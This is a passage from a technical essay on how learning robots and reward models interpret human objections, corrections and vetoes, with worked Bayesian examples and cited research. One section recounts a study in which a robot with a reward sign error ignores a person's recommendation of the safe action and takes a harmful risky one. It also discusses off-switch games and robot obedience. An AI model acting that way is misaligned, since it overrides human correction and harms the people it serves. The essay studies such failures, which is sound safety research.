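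The robot also cannot tell from the press alone whether the woman in the canteen objected to its speed, its route past a child or the height of the stack of glasses. As in the case of the diner who objected in the evening, the learner needs further evidence or a well-informed prior to account for the woman's objection.

### When β is wrong

So far the learner has used the person's true β. Ghosal and colleagues observe that in practice developers usually set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback. They prove that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A person with a true β of 3 mistakenly stops a plan worth +1 about once in 21 such plans. If the learner assumes a β of 10, it calculates the probability of this mistake as about 1 in 22,000. One such mistake then multiplies the odds in favour of "bad"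 by 22,000, when it should multiply them by 20.

Assuming too low a β is less dangerous. If the person never makes mistakes, no other reward function has a higher likelihood than the true one, whatever β the learner assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side without a good estimate. This protects the learned objective from mistaken presses, but it also weakens justified ones. If the learner assumes a β of 1 for a person whose true β is 3, her press has a ratio of 2.7, and it takes three presses to have the effect one should have had.

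They also tested whether learners can estimate β from people who are given a known goal. In simulated grid worlds, an estimated β led to better rewards than the default of 1 when the feedback was very noisy or the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic. In a study with seven people, the estimate improved learning from demonstrations given through a deliberately awkward interface. It made little difference for comparisons, which the participants found easy. Emergency presses would be harder to calibrate this way, because a person calmly following instructions may make different mistakes from someone who is frightened.

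Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. They use a language model to estimate the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and lower β from nearly 1 towards 0 as that probability rises. In their main tests, three quarters of the training labels favoured the biased answer. Models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. When the scores of two answers differ by 5, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the ceiling from 148 to 1.6. A sound objection that the language model incorrectly attributes to bias would therefore lose almost all its influence.

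Adjusting β can't fix every error in the model of the person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she saw both concludes that the nearby reward is not much smaller. Someone equally short-sighted might press a robot's off switch whenever it backs away from a table to make room for her. Her repeated presses would make the learner more confident in the wrong objective.

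### A model that is right on average

No model of human behaviour is exact, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that the harm can be large when actions lie on a continuous scale. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible person for whom those actions are the most likely ones and whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Yet the reward function the learner infers from those actions has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

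In the illustration, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter θ near 1 favours high numbers, and a θ near 0 favours low ones. The learner sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But when θ is almost exactly 0, this person greatly overvalues a tiny interval around the number she chose. The interval can be so narrow that her behaviour hardly differs from the model overall, even though the likelihood of the one observed action is completely different.

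The construction is artificial, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan say, because the quirk affects exactly the actions in the data. But a milder form of the problem needs no such coincidence. Suppose people stop a good action by mistake once in 1,000 times, but the learner assumes once in a million. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these error rates is only about 0.006, since both imply that almost nobody will press. Yet a clear-cut press should have a ratio of 999, and the learner gives it 999,999. The divergence averages over everything a person might do, so rare actions hardly affect it. A decisive observation is an action that the favoured hypothesis made rare, so a model can be most wrong about it with little effect on the average.

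Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also prove an encouraging result. If the log-likelihood of every action curves downwards by at least c in every direction as the reward parameters change, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

Improving the model then lowers the limit on the error. The condition is similar to the one that makes ERM stable, and it rules out sudden quirks like the one in the illustration. In simulated grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. The same was true for a model built from the landings of ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity, when the learner's assumptions moved gradually towards that model.

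These results are good reason to trust rewards learned from many demonstrations. In the landing game with simulated players, each data set contained 10,000 observations. The theorem bounds the average error over all the data sets a person might produce, but not the error after one particular press. To bound that error, a developer needs to know how often people press the switch when nothing is wrong.

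## One demonstration that breaks a supposed rule

People want robots to obey some rules without exception, such as never blocking a fire exit. A learner can try to infer these rules by watching people who already obey them, an approach called constraint inference. The learner knows the ordinary goal, such as reaching a table quickly, and looks for behaviour that would serve this goal well but that people avoid. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes an inferred constraint as a ban on highly rewarding behaviour that the expert chose to avoid. In the strictest version of this method, a single demonstration that breaks a supposed rule can have an infinite likelihood ratio against that rule.

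### Slow support and instant refutation

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume noisily rational demonstrators who never break a rule. The probability that a demonstrator takes a permitted path ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(β × R(ξ)) / Z

where R(ξ) is the total reward of the path and Z is the sum of exp(β × R) over all permitted paths. A path that breaks a rule has a probability of zero. Adding a rule removes some paths, and because Z then has fewer terms, all the remaining paths become more probable. The learner selects a rule in three steps:

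1. Calculate how often people would take each path if the unknown rule did not exist.
2. Discard every candidate rule that any demonstration breaks, because the demonstrations would have a likelihood of zero under it.
3. From the remaining candidates, choose the rule that removes the largest share of the expected paths.

Suppose waiters walk from the kitchen to a table across a floor divided into squares, and five routes are equally short. One of them crosses the square in front of the fire exit. Without a rule, each route has a probability of 0.2. If a rule forbids crossing that square, the other four routes each have a probability of 0.25. Each waiter who takes one of those four multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.25/0.2, or 1.25. Ten such waiters multiply the odds by 9.3, and it takes 31 to multiply them by 1,000. If the next waiter crosses the square, the rule's probability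 falls to zero, because that route has a probability of 0.2 without the rule and zero with it.

If people would otherwise break a rule with probability p, each demonstration that respects it has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p) in favour of the rule. For a square that only 1% of waiters would otherwise cross, the learner needs 688 demonstrations to reach 1,000 to 1. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number needed by choosing where demonstrators start and finish. If 90% of waiters would otherwise cross the square on the way to a particular table, each one who walks around the square favours the rule by 10 to 1, and three are enough.

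Scobee and Sastry tested their method with 100 simulated demonstrations on a 9-by-9 grid. The method correctly inferred prohibitions on cells, moves and terrain features, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected an obstacle in the middle, but missed some of the squares it covered and wrongly marked three squares as forbidden.

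Such false alarms are a risk because the maximum-likelihood set of rules forbids everything that nobody has done yet. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one rule at a time and stop when the next one would bring the predicted paths closer to the demonstrated ones by less than a set threshold. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the demonstrations. For a rule that nobody has broken, the improvement is −ln(1 − p), where p is the share of expected paths that the rule removes, so their threshold of 0.1 admits only rules that remove at least 9.5% of those paths. A rule that removes 5% would not pass even if a million people had obeyed it, whereas a Bayesian learner starting at even odds would be practically certain of it after a few hundred. A single violation still eliminates a rule under this method, even though averaging limits how much support the rule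 can gain.

### Popper's asymmetry and the power of a veto

Karl Popper built a philosophy of science on the same asymmetry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no number of observations can verify a universal law, but one genuine counter-instance refutes it. He also regarded every scientific theory as a prohibition. For example, the law of conservation of energy forbids perpetual motion machines, much as the canteen rule forbids crossing a square.

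Popper counted a successful prediction in a theory's favour only if the prediction was risky, meaning that it could easily have failed. The ratio 1/(1 − p) measures that risk. It is 10 when most waiters would otherwise have crossed the square and 1.01 when hardly any would. But Popper would not have agreed that the rule becomes more probable, since he thought the best theories have a great deal of content and are therefore improbable.

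Popper also distinguished the logic of refutation from its practice. In practice, a single apparent counter-instance is never enough, because it may come from a biased observer or a faulty measurement. Scientists have to decide whether to accept the report, and Popper compared their decision to a jury's verdict, which a court can later revise. Strict constraint inference skips this decision and treats every demonstration as genuine, with no way to reject one later.

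Suppose the learner assumes that a person vetoes a plan if and only if it breaks one of her rules. This assumption is strict, much like the unlimited β that turned choices into constraints, so one veto rules out every objective that permits the plan, however many other plans she has approved.

The learner finds out more from her veto when the plan has fewer features that might be forbidden. If each of ten features may be forbidden or allowed, there are 1,024 possible objectives. Vetoing a plan with only one of these features, such as passing the fire exit, eliminates half of the objectives. Vetoing a plan that passes the exit, carries glasses and moves fast eliminates only the 128 objectives that allow all three. Approving that plan would have eliminated the other 896. After the veto, as with the diner who objected in the evening, the learner needs more evidence to find out which of the three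 features was wrong.

### A slip that erases a rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving any statement a probability of 0 or 1 unless logic alone makes it false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Once a hypothesis has a probability of 0, no later evidence can raise it, because 0 multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still 0.

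A cautious prior does not solve the problem in the canteen. The probability of the fire-exit rule may start at 50% and rise to 99.9% after 31 waiters, but one observation with zero likelihood under the rule still reduces it to zero. Suppose the waiter who crossed the square was distracted, and the next 10,000 waiters all keep clear of it. The rule's probability stays at zero, and the learner has to treat their behaviour as a coincidence with a probability of 0.8¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

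More data makes such an accident more likely. If waiters cross the square by mistake on 1% of their walks, 100 demonstrations have a 37% chance of containing no mistake, and 500 have a 0.7% chance. A strict learner with a large data set will almost certainly reject the true rule. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method requires demonstrations without any violations, and suggest relaxing this requirement in future work. Until then, a developer would have to remove the bad demonstrations, which is difficult without already knowing the rule.

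A mistaken veto is also permanent under a strict model, but it usually just makes the robot avoid a harmless option, while a mistaken demonstration can make it discard a safety rule.

The learner can lose a sound rule even if no demonstrator makes a mistake. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* shows that constraint inference generally recovers a set that includes both the failures and the situations from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure. For example, waiters with heavy trolleys avoid both a staircase and the last few squares before it, where they could not stop in time. A waiter with a light trolley can safely use those squares. If the learner's only candidate rule bans both the squares and the stairs, that waiter's demonstration refutes the whole rule, and the learner loses the ban on the stairs too.

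### Giving violations a price

Some violations are accidents caused by the environment, such as a slippery floor. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) allows for these by tolerating a set chance of violation (25% in its test). With 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid, the first five prohibitions it selected were real. The sixth was a mistake, at the edge of the area the demonstrators had covered.

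To allow for people's own mistakes, a learner can treat a rule as "soft". In Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, each violation subtracts a penalty w from the reward. A path that breaks the rule is then improbable but not impossible. With β = 1, a crossing in the five-route canteen counts against the rule by

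0.8 × exp(w) + 0.2

This is the upper limit on one demonstration's effect, and it is finite for any finite penalty. Starting from even odds, the table shows the effect after 31 waiters have avoided the square and one has crossed it.

| Penalty for crossing | One avoidance, in favour of the rule | One crossing, against the rule | Odds after 31 avoidances and one crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 6.1 | 59 to 1 for the rule |
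| 5 | 1.25 | 119 | 8 to 1 for the rule |
| 10 | 1.25 | about 17,600 | 17 to 1 against the rule |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | Infinite | The rule is eliminated |

In this model, the penalty represents how bad a violation is and also determines how rarely people commit one. As a result, one slip most easily overturns the rules that protect against the worst harms. A developer can avoid this by assuming a separate rate of inattention. If waiters forget the rule on 1% of walks and then choose among all five routes, the probability of a crossing under the rule is at least 0.2%, compared with 20% without it. One crossing can then count against the rule by at most 100 to 1, however severe the penalty.

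A learner that doesn't know the penalty can infer it together with the rule. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) does this with BICRL, a method that keeps a posterior over possible constraints. BICRL repeatedly proposes a set of forbidden states and a penalty, and checks how probable they make the demonstrations (*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). It can learn from imperfect demonstrations, and in Papadimitriou and colleagues' tests it inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer behaviour. The tests mainly used environments with a limited number of separate states, because sampling sets of forbidden states becomes impractical in continuous ones.

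Joint inference lets the learner keep a rule but lower its estimate of how strict the rule is. Suppose that, if the fire-exit rule exists, penalties of 2, 5 and 10 are initially equally probable. After 31 avoidances and one crossing, the odds are still 22 to 1 that there is a rule, but the probability that it is the mildest version is 88%. That probability would have been 15% if the last waiter had also avoided the square. Treating the rule as less strict is right if waiters may cross when they have a good reason, but dangerous if this waiter was careless.

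Papadimitriou and Brown's own method learns from demonstrations that people sort into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. People can also specify how far apart the groups should be, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison shows which path is better but not by how much. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid two regions with true penalties of 10 and 100. Other tests used a robot arm and two simulated walking robots. Overall, the method inferred constraints of differing severity more accurately than existing methods.

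The formula divides each demonstration's total reward by its number of steps, so that long and short demonstrations are comparable. This weakens the evidence from a brief violation. For example, if two 50-step paths are identical except that one spends a single step in the region with a penalty of 100, their average rewards differ by 2. Without the extra margin between groups and with β = 1, a person's preference for the violating path then gives a likelihood ratio of only about 4 to 1 against the rule. With total rewards, the ratio would be about 10⁴³. The developer can compensate for the averaging by raising β.

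### Recent methods, strict and soft

Many methods in robotics infer limits from the mathematical conditions that the best path must satisfy. If a demonstrator drives along the edge of an area when cutting through it would be faster, these methods infer that a limit at that edge rules out the short cut. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, point out that such methods need demonstrations that touch the limits in the right places and never cross them. They replaced the strict conditions with penalty functions. In simulations of three systems with noisy demonstrations, their method outperformed earlier ways of relaxing the conditions.

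Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, still assume that every demonstration obeys the unknown rule. To learn what the rule forbids, they generate imaginary behaviour that is close to the demonstrations but would have earned more reward, and treat it as an example of what the demonstrators were avoiding. In simulated control tasks, this method recovered constraints better and led to safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from a fixed data set.

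The two versions would respond very differently to a demonstrator's slip. When the form of the rule is known, such as a circle of unknown size, the learner considers only rules that every step of every demonstration obeys, so one slip eliminates the true rule. When the form is unknown, a neural network learns the rule by minimising an average loss over the demonstrated steps, and a violation adds the square of its size to that loss. A slip then shifts the learned rule without eliminating it, and a small slip among many steps shifts it only slightly.

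Some methods score a path by estimating the probability that each step is safe and multiplying these probabilities. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) call this test "very strict" in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. If 99 steps are each 99% likely to be safe and one is 1% likely, the whole path scores 0.4%. Their alternative, SafeQIL, assesses each state separately, so a robot that has entered a doubtful state can still learn to return to a safe one.

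SafeQIL judges a state's safety by how likely it is to be one that people demonstrated. Suppose a classifier learns this by comparing equal numbers of human demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, and the robot crosses the fire-exit square on 20% of its attempts. If one waiter in 100 crossed it, the best estimate of the probability that a crossing came from a waiter is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or about 5%. If only one in 10,000 did, it is 0.05%. The weight of a single crossing therefore shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of human demonstrations, which it does not do under strict inference. The estimate is the same whether the waiter was careless or knew that the exit was closed for repairs.

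## One correction that no candidate objective explains

A robot arm carrying a cup to a table passes close to a woman, so she pushes it away. The robot's candidate objectives are weighted sums of a few features of its path, such as its height above the table, but none of these features measures how close the arm comes to a person. Her push also lowers the arm slightly, and the robot infers that she wants cups carried closer to the table. It then moves lower, but nothing in its new objective keeps it away from her.

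Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) use this case in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* to show what can go wrong when a robot's list of objectives doesn't include the one a person has in mind. Statisticians call such a model misspecified.

### Was the push about a known feature?

After a push, the robot works out how its whole path would bend in that direction. It then compares the features of the corrected path with those of the path it had planned. The usual learning rule is

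new weights = old weights − α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

The weights are penalties on features, and α sets the step size. If the push lowers the arm, the penalty on height increases. The rule doesn't distinguish intended changes from side effects, so any change the push causes in a known feature also changes that feature's weight.

Bobu and colleagues add a test of whether the person was trying to change a known feature at all:

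1. Find the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features as much as her actual push u did. The efficiency of her push is β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)], where k is the number of joints and ‖u‖² measures effort.
2. Turn β̂ into a probability that the push was relevant, meaning that she wanted to correct a feature the robot has. The conversion uses earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
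3. Multiply the usual change in the weights by a number between 0 and 1, which rises with this probability.

Suppose a person pushes a seven-jointed arm with an effort of 10. If she pushes almost straight down, the smallest push with the same effect on height might have an effort of 9, so β̂ is 3.5. If she pushes sideways and the arm drops a little, an effort of 1 might have been enough, so β̂ is only 0.39. Someone who wanted to lower the cup would have pushed down. A low β̂, like a low β for a noisily rational person, means that the action looks almost random as a way of pursuing any objective on the list.

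To test the efficiency estimate, the researchers asked 12 people to push a moving arm once, to correct its height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They analysed the recordings as if the robot had only some of these features, so the same push could be relevant in one analysis and irrelevant in another. Relevant pushes had a significantly higher β̂ (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Irrelevant pushes scored close to zero but still changed the known features considerably, so the usual rule would have learned from them. The scores of relevant pushes varied widely because some people pushed more skilfully than others, so a clumsy push about a known feature could lose some of its effect.

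In a second study, also with 12 people, the robot learned while they corrected it. Each person tried the usual rule and the new one on four tasks, two in which the robot had the feature they were correcting and two in which it didn't. The researchers measured how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the desired path. When the feature was missing, the new rule brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the rules performed equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but they did not feel that the robot understood their wishes any better (p = 0.46).

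### Avoiding a false lesson by discarding the objection

That last result is not surprising, because the new rule learns less from a push it can't explain. The robot no longer lowers the cup by mistake, but it passes just as close to the woman as before. This is better than adding a second fault, yet it is the opposite of uptake, because her objection leaves the learned objective almost unchanged.

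Pushing again does not help much. If each sideways push has 1% of its normal effect, a hundred of them do what one normal push does, which is lower the cup. The rule resembles learning with Student-t errors, where the most surprising answers had the least influence.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead keeps a joint posterior over the objective and β. In one simulation, a demonstration kept a cup away from a person's body, but the robot had features only for efficiency, the table and a laptop. The posterior was spread almost evenly over the objectives and concentrated at the lowest values of β. When β is zero, the demonstration is no evidence for any objective, so the posterior for the objective equals the prior.

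If β is low under every objective, the list of objectives may be incomplete. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could then stop and ask for clarification, while one assisting a person at close quarters might dismiss the correction. Asking gives the robot a chance to understand the objection.

The warning can also fail to appear. A wish outside the list may look like a slightly noisy version of an objective on it, and Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the list becomes richer. Each correction may then fit some objective on the list, even though no single objective fits them all. In such cases, one objection is not enough even to show that the list is incomplete.

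Sometimes the next correction explains the previous one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person who pushes one arm away from an obstacle also brings the arms closer together, and a robot that interprets this push alone infers that she wants the bag squeezed. Her next push, which moves the other arm, corrects this inference. In the paper's experiments, people conveyed their objectives best to a robot that interpreted the corrections as a sequence.

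A similar choice between learning something false and learning nothing arises when people have limited control over a robot. Suppose the best path someone can demonstrate with a joystick still spills some coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, prove that a robot that overestimates what she could have shown may become certain of the wrong objective, such as that she wants coffee spilled, while one that underestimates her options will at worst learn nothing. They recommend erring towards underestimation, which is more cautious but can mean the robot learns nothing from a sound demonstration.

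### A sign error that no instruction can correct

A programming mistake can also make the list of objectives wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The safe action is always worth 1 to a person, and the risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person knows θ and recommends an action, but the robot knows only the formula. In 10% of cases, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of the minus.

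| θ | True value of the risky action | Value with the sign error | Value of the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −50 | 54 | 1 |

With the correct formula, the robot follows the recommendation. It assumes that the person recommends the better action except for a small fraction ε of the time, below 1%, when she picks at random. A recommendation of the safe action is therefore at least 199 times as probable if θ is 1 as if θ is 0.

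With the sign error, the risky action looks better for both values of θ, so the robot expects the person to recommend it either way. Under both hypotheses, she would recommend the safe action only by random choice, with probability ε/2. The likelihood ratio is then 1 instead of at least 199, and the robot takes the risky action whatever she recommends.

In 5% of cases the formula is wrong and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative however well she chooses her recommendations. If her recommendations are always right, it is −1.05.

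The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, and in the off-switch game that kind of uncertainty gave a robot a reason to wait for a person's decision. Carey points out that this guarantee depends on the robot having the right reward function and prior. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system contains errors.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general result. A robot that acts on its best estimate of the objective will carry out an order only if some candidate objective makes that order the best action. Suppose an objective is a pair of weights on two features, and three actions have feature values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the weights have a positive sum, and the first is best if the sum is negative. No weights make the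 middle action better than both others, so a person cannot make the robot prefer it, however often she orders it.

### Why a posterior cannot reject every hypothesis

Suppose a push has a probability of one in a million under objective A and one in a billion under objective B. Starting from even odds, the posterior favours A by 1,000 to 1. It would be the same if the probabilities were 50% and 0.05%, because it depends only on their ratio. The posterior therefore doesn't show that the push was very unlikely under both objectives.

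In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) regard this as a basic limit on Bayesian learning. Updating can only move probability among hypotheses in the prior, so for a purely Bayesian learner the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

More data can make matters worse. Under fairly mild conditions, the posterior probability of a hypothesis h after n observations is roughly proportional to

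prior(h) × exp(−n × [d(h) − d*])

Here d(h) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution of the data and the one h predicts, and d* is the smallest divergence on the list. As in the canteen, multiplying by n turns a tiny lead into very large odds, even if every hypothesis on the list is wrong. The learner becomes almost certain of the closest approximation, which may still be wrong about what matters. For the arm, an objective about height could predict most of a person's corrections fairly well and still leave out her safety.

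A learner can add a hypothesis called "none of these", but can update it only if the hypothesis assigns a probability to each observation, and a hypothesis that describes no particular objective doesn't. Suppose the known objectives have a combined prior of 99% and all give the observed push a probability of one in a million. If "none of these" makes 1,000 kinds of push equally probable, its posterior rises from 1% to 91%. If it makes a million kinds equally probable, its posterior stays at 1%. Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding such a hypothesis usually changes the posterior substantially and can't be treated as a small technical correction.

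The 2018 method for the robot arm includes a limited version of "none of these", the possibility that a push was irrelevant. The researchers could give it usable probabilities because they had recorded pushes about features they then hid from the robot. But "irrelevant" doesn't specify a reward function, so the robot can only act on its old objective.

### Checking a model without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi's own solution is to test the whole model from outside, without asking Bayes' rule to reject it. In a posterior predictive check, an analyst

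1. draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior,
2. uses it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one,
3. calculates some summary of the simulated data, such as the number of objections, and
4. repeats this many times to see how often the simulated summary is as extreme as the real one.

Suppose the canteen robot's model predicts that 1% of diners who agreed to give up their plates will object by mistake. Ten of 1,000 such diners object, which matches the prediction. But five of the ten were among the 100 diners sitting by the window. Only about 0.3% of simulated data sets have five or more objections from those seats, which suggests that the model is missing something about the diners there. The evidence is weaker if the analyst picked the worst of ten equally large seating areas after looking at the data, because at least one area would have five or more objections by chance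 about 3% of the time.

The analyst could find this problem without an alternative hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi compare the situation to physics at the start of the twentieth century, when the failures of Newtonian theory were clear before relativity and quantum mechanics could replace it. They also describe a study of redrawn electoral districts in the United States. The first model assumed that redrawing shifted one party's advantage by a constant amount. A graph of the data against the model's predictions showed that this assumption was wrong and in which direction. A revised model led to the different conclusion that redrawing mainly reduced partisan bias.

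Some Bayesians see no place for such tests. They argue that if a prior covers every possibility an analyst is willing to consider, there is nothing left to reject it in favour of. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can write down such a prior. Statisticians also disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are sensitive enough, since they use the same data to fit the model and to test it.

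Sensitivity is a serious problem when there is only one objection. At an error rate of 1%, one objection among 1,000 reports is nothing unusual, and a check on the number of objections won't detect a fault. If the assumed rate is one in a million, only 0.1% of simulated data sets contain an objection, so the same report stands out. Model checking therefore depends on the assumed noise much as a likelihood ratio does. A push carries more information than a button press because it has a direction and a strength, so β̂ can flag a single push.

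Milli and colleagues built a similar check into a simulated robot. They proved that a robot acting on the single most likely objective, with a suitable limit on the size of the weights, will always follow a person's first order if some candidate objective makes that order best. A robot that would often disobey first orders is therefore probably missing a feature. Their robot obeyed its first ten orders unconditionally and calculated what share of them it would have followed if each had been the first. If the share was too low, it kept obeying every order, though it still had no objective that explained them. It earned more reward than a robot without the check when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

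### Learning the missing feature

To learn from the woman's objection, the robot needs a feature for distance from her body. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) use an unexplained correction as a signal to learn a missing feature. If β̂ is below a threshold, the robot asks her for feature traces. In each trace, she places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, such as right beside her, and moves it away until she is comfortable.

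The robot assumes that the feature decreases along the trace, apart from small errors, so each pair of positions provides a comparison. It uses these comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a neural network that gives every position a value between 0 and 1. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. Ten traces, with further comparisons that match up their starting and end points, provide 7,500. The robot then adds the new feature to its objective with a weight of zero and uses the push it could not explain to set the weight.

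This comes much closer to uptake than discarding the push does. The objection first shows that something is missing, and once the person has taught the robot what that is, the same objection changes the learned objective in the intended direction. Its influence comes from the additional teaching it prompts, not from an extreme likelihood ratio.

In tests on a real robot arm, the researchers withheld features for distance from a laptop, height above a table and distance from a person, one at a time. The method recovered the true reward more accurately than a neural network trained directly on demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. Twelve people then taught the same three features to a simulated arm, with ten traces for each feature. Their features were far more accurate than untrained ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.0964). But the researchers had told them which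 features to teach, and all twelve had technical backgrounds. People who push a robot on impulse may find it harder to identify what bothered them, and a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to demonstrate by moving an arm. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that a rival method performs better when features are missing.

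Adding a feature after every unexplained correction can also be a mistake, because the robot may already have the right feature but have learned it in a way that fails in a new room. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that the robot's list of features would then keep growing and produce spurious correlations. Its method first tests whether a feature is missing or poorly learned, and trains the existing feature further if that is enough.

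When a person objects by moving the robot's arm, the cause of the objection can be unclear. If a cup stands beside a laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets the person move the objects in a virtual scene while the robot's motion stays fixed. In the researchers' test, no model could tell from arm movements alone that the laptop was the problem. When the edits moved only the laptop, one of their models learned a feature close to the correct one. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so the test does not show how well other people would choose them.

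### Questions about weakly taught features

Sometimes a robot has the right feature but has learned little about it from the person's teaching. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for such features in demonstrations. If someone always keeps a mug upright but passes a laptop at many distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the mug. In the paper's model, the demonstrations depend on the product of a feature's weight and the attention she paid to it, so a small product could come from low weight or low attention. The robot names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

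Demonstrating again is hard for someone who struggled the first time. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) replaces the new demonstrations with choices between two paths. Before asking, the robot changes its belief about the weights. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, holds the weights of apparently irrelevant ones near zero and treats all weights as equally likely for the weakly taught ones. Its questions then concentrate on the weakly taught features. The robot also tells the person which feature to focus on.

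In simulations, the paths the robot rated highest had 13.0% more reward on average after five questions with the changed belief than with standard methods for choosing questions. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the changed belief and the explanations each improved learning significantly, and they worked best together. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113).

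These questions can recover an objection that earlier teaching had obscured, but only if the robot already has a feature for what the objection is about. A robot without a feature for distance from people would never ask the woman about it. Even if the robot has that feature, the language model that is used to identify relevant features for the task might mark it as irrelevant. The robot would then start with the feature's weight held near zero and ask about other features instead.

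## One dissenting annotator: wrong objective or wrong report?

A chatbot tells a parent how much of a medicine to give a child. Its learned objective scores the answer highly, but one annotator marks it as harmful. Either the objective is wrong about answers like this one, or the annotator's report is wrong. A click on "harmful" provides none of the clues that the robot arm got from a push.

### How the blame divides

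Suppose annotators are careful and correct on 95% of answers and flip a coin on the other 5%. If the objective is wrong about the dose, an annotator objects with probability 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975. If it is right, an annotator objects only because of a coin flip, with probability 0.025. The likelihood ratio is 0.975/0.025 = 39, so if the odds in favour of the objective were 10,000 to 1, they are still about 256 to 1 after one objection.

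The same calculation also gives a verdict on the annotator. Before she answered, the probability that she would flip a coin was 5%. After her objection it is 99.6%, while the probability that the objective is wrong has risen only from 0.01% to 0.39%. The learner puts nearly all the blame on her. If other annotators check the same answer and also object, the blame moves:

| Objections | Odds on the objective | Probability that the objective is wrong | Probability that the first annotator flipped a coin |
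|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 to 1 for | 0.01% | 5% |
| 1 | 256 to 1 for | 0.39% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 6.6 to 1 for | 13% | 87% |
| 3 | 5.9 to 1 against | 86% | 17% |

Three independent objections have a combined ratio of 39³, or about 59,000, which is enough to overturn the objective. They also restore the first annotator's credibility without any further input from her.

If a false objection has probability f, the likelihood ratio from one objection can't exceed 1/f, because no hypothesis can give an objection a probability above 1. In the example, this limit is 40. For one objection to overturn odds of 10,000 to 1, false objections must occur less than once in 10,000 answers.

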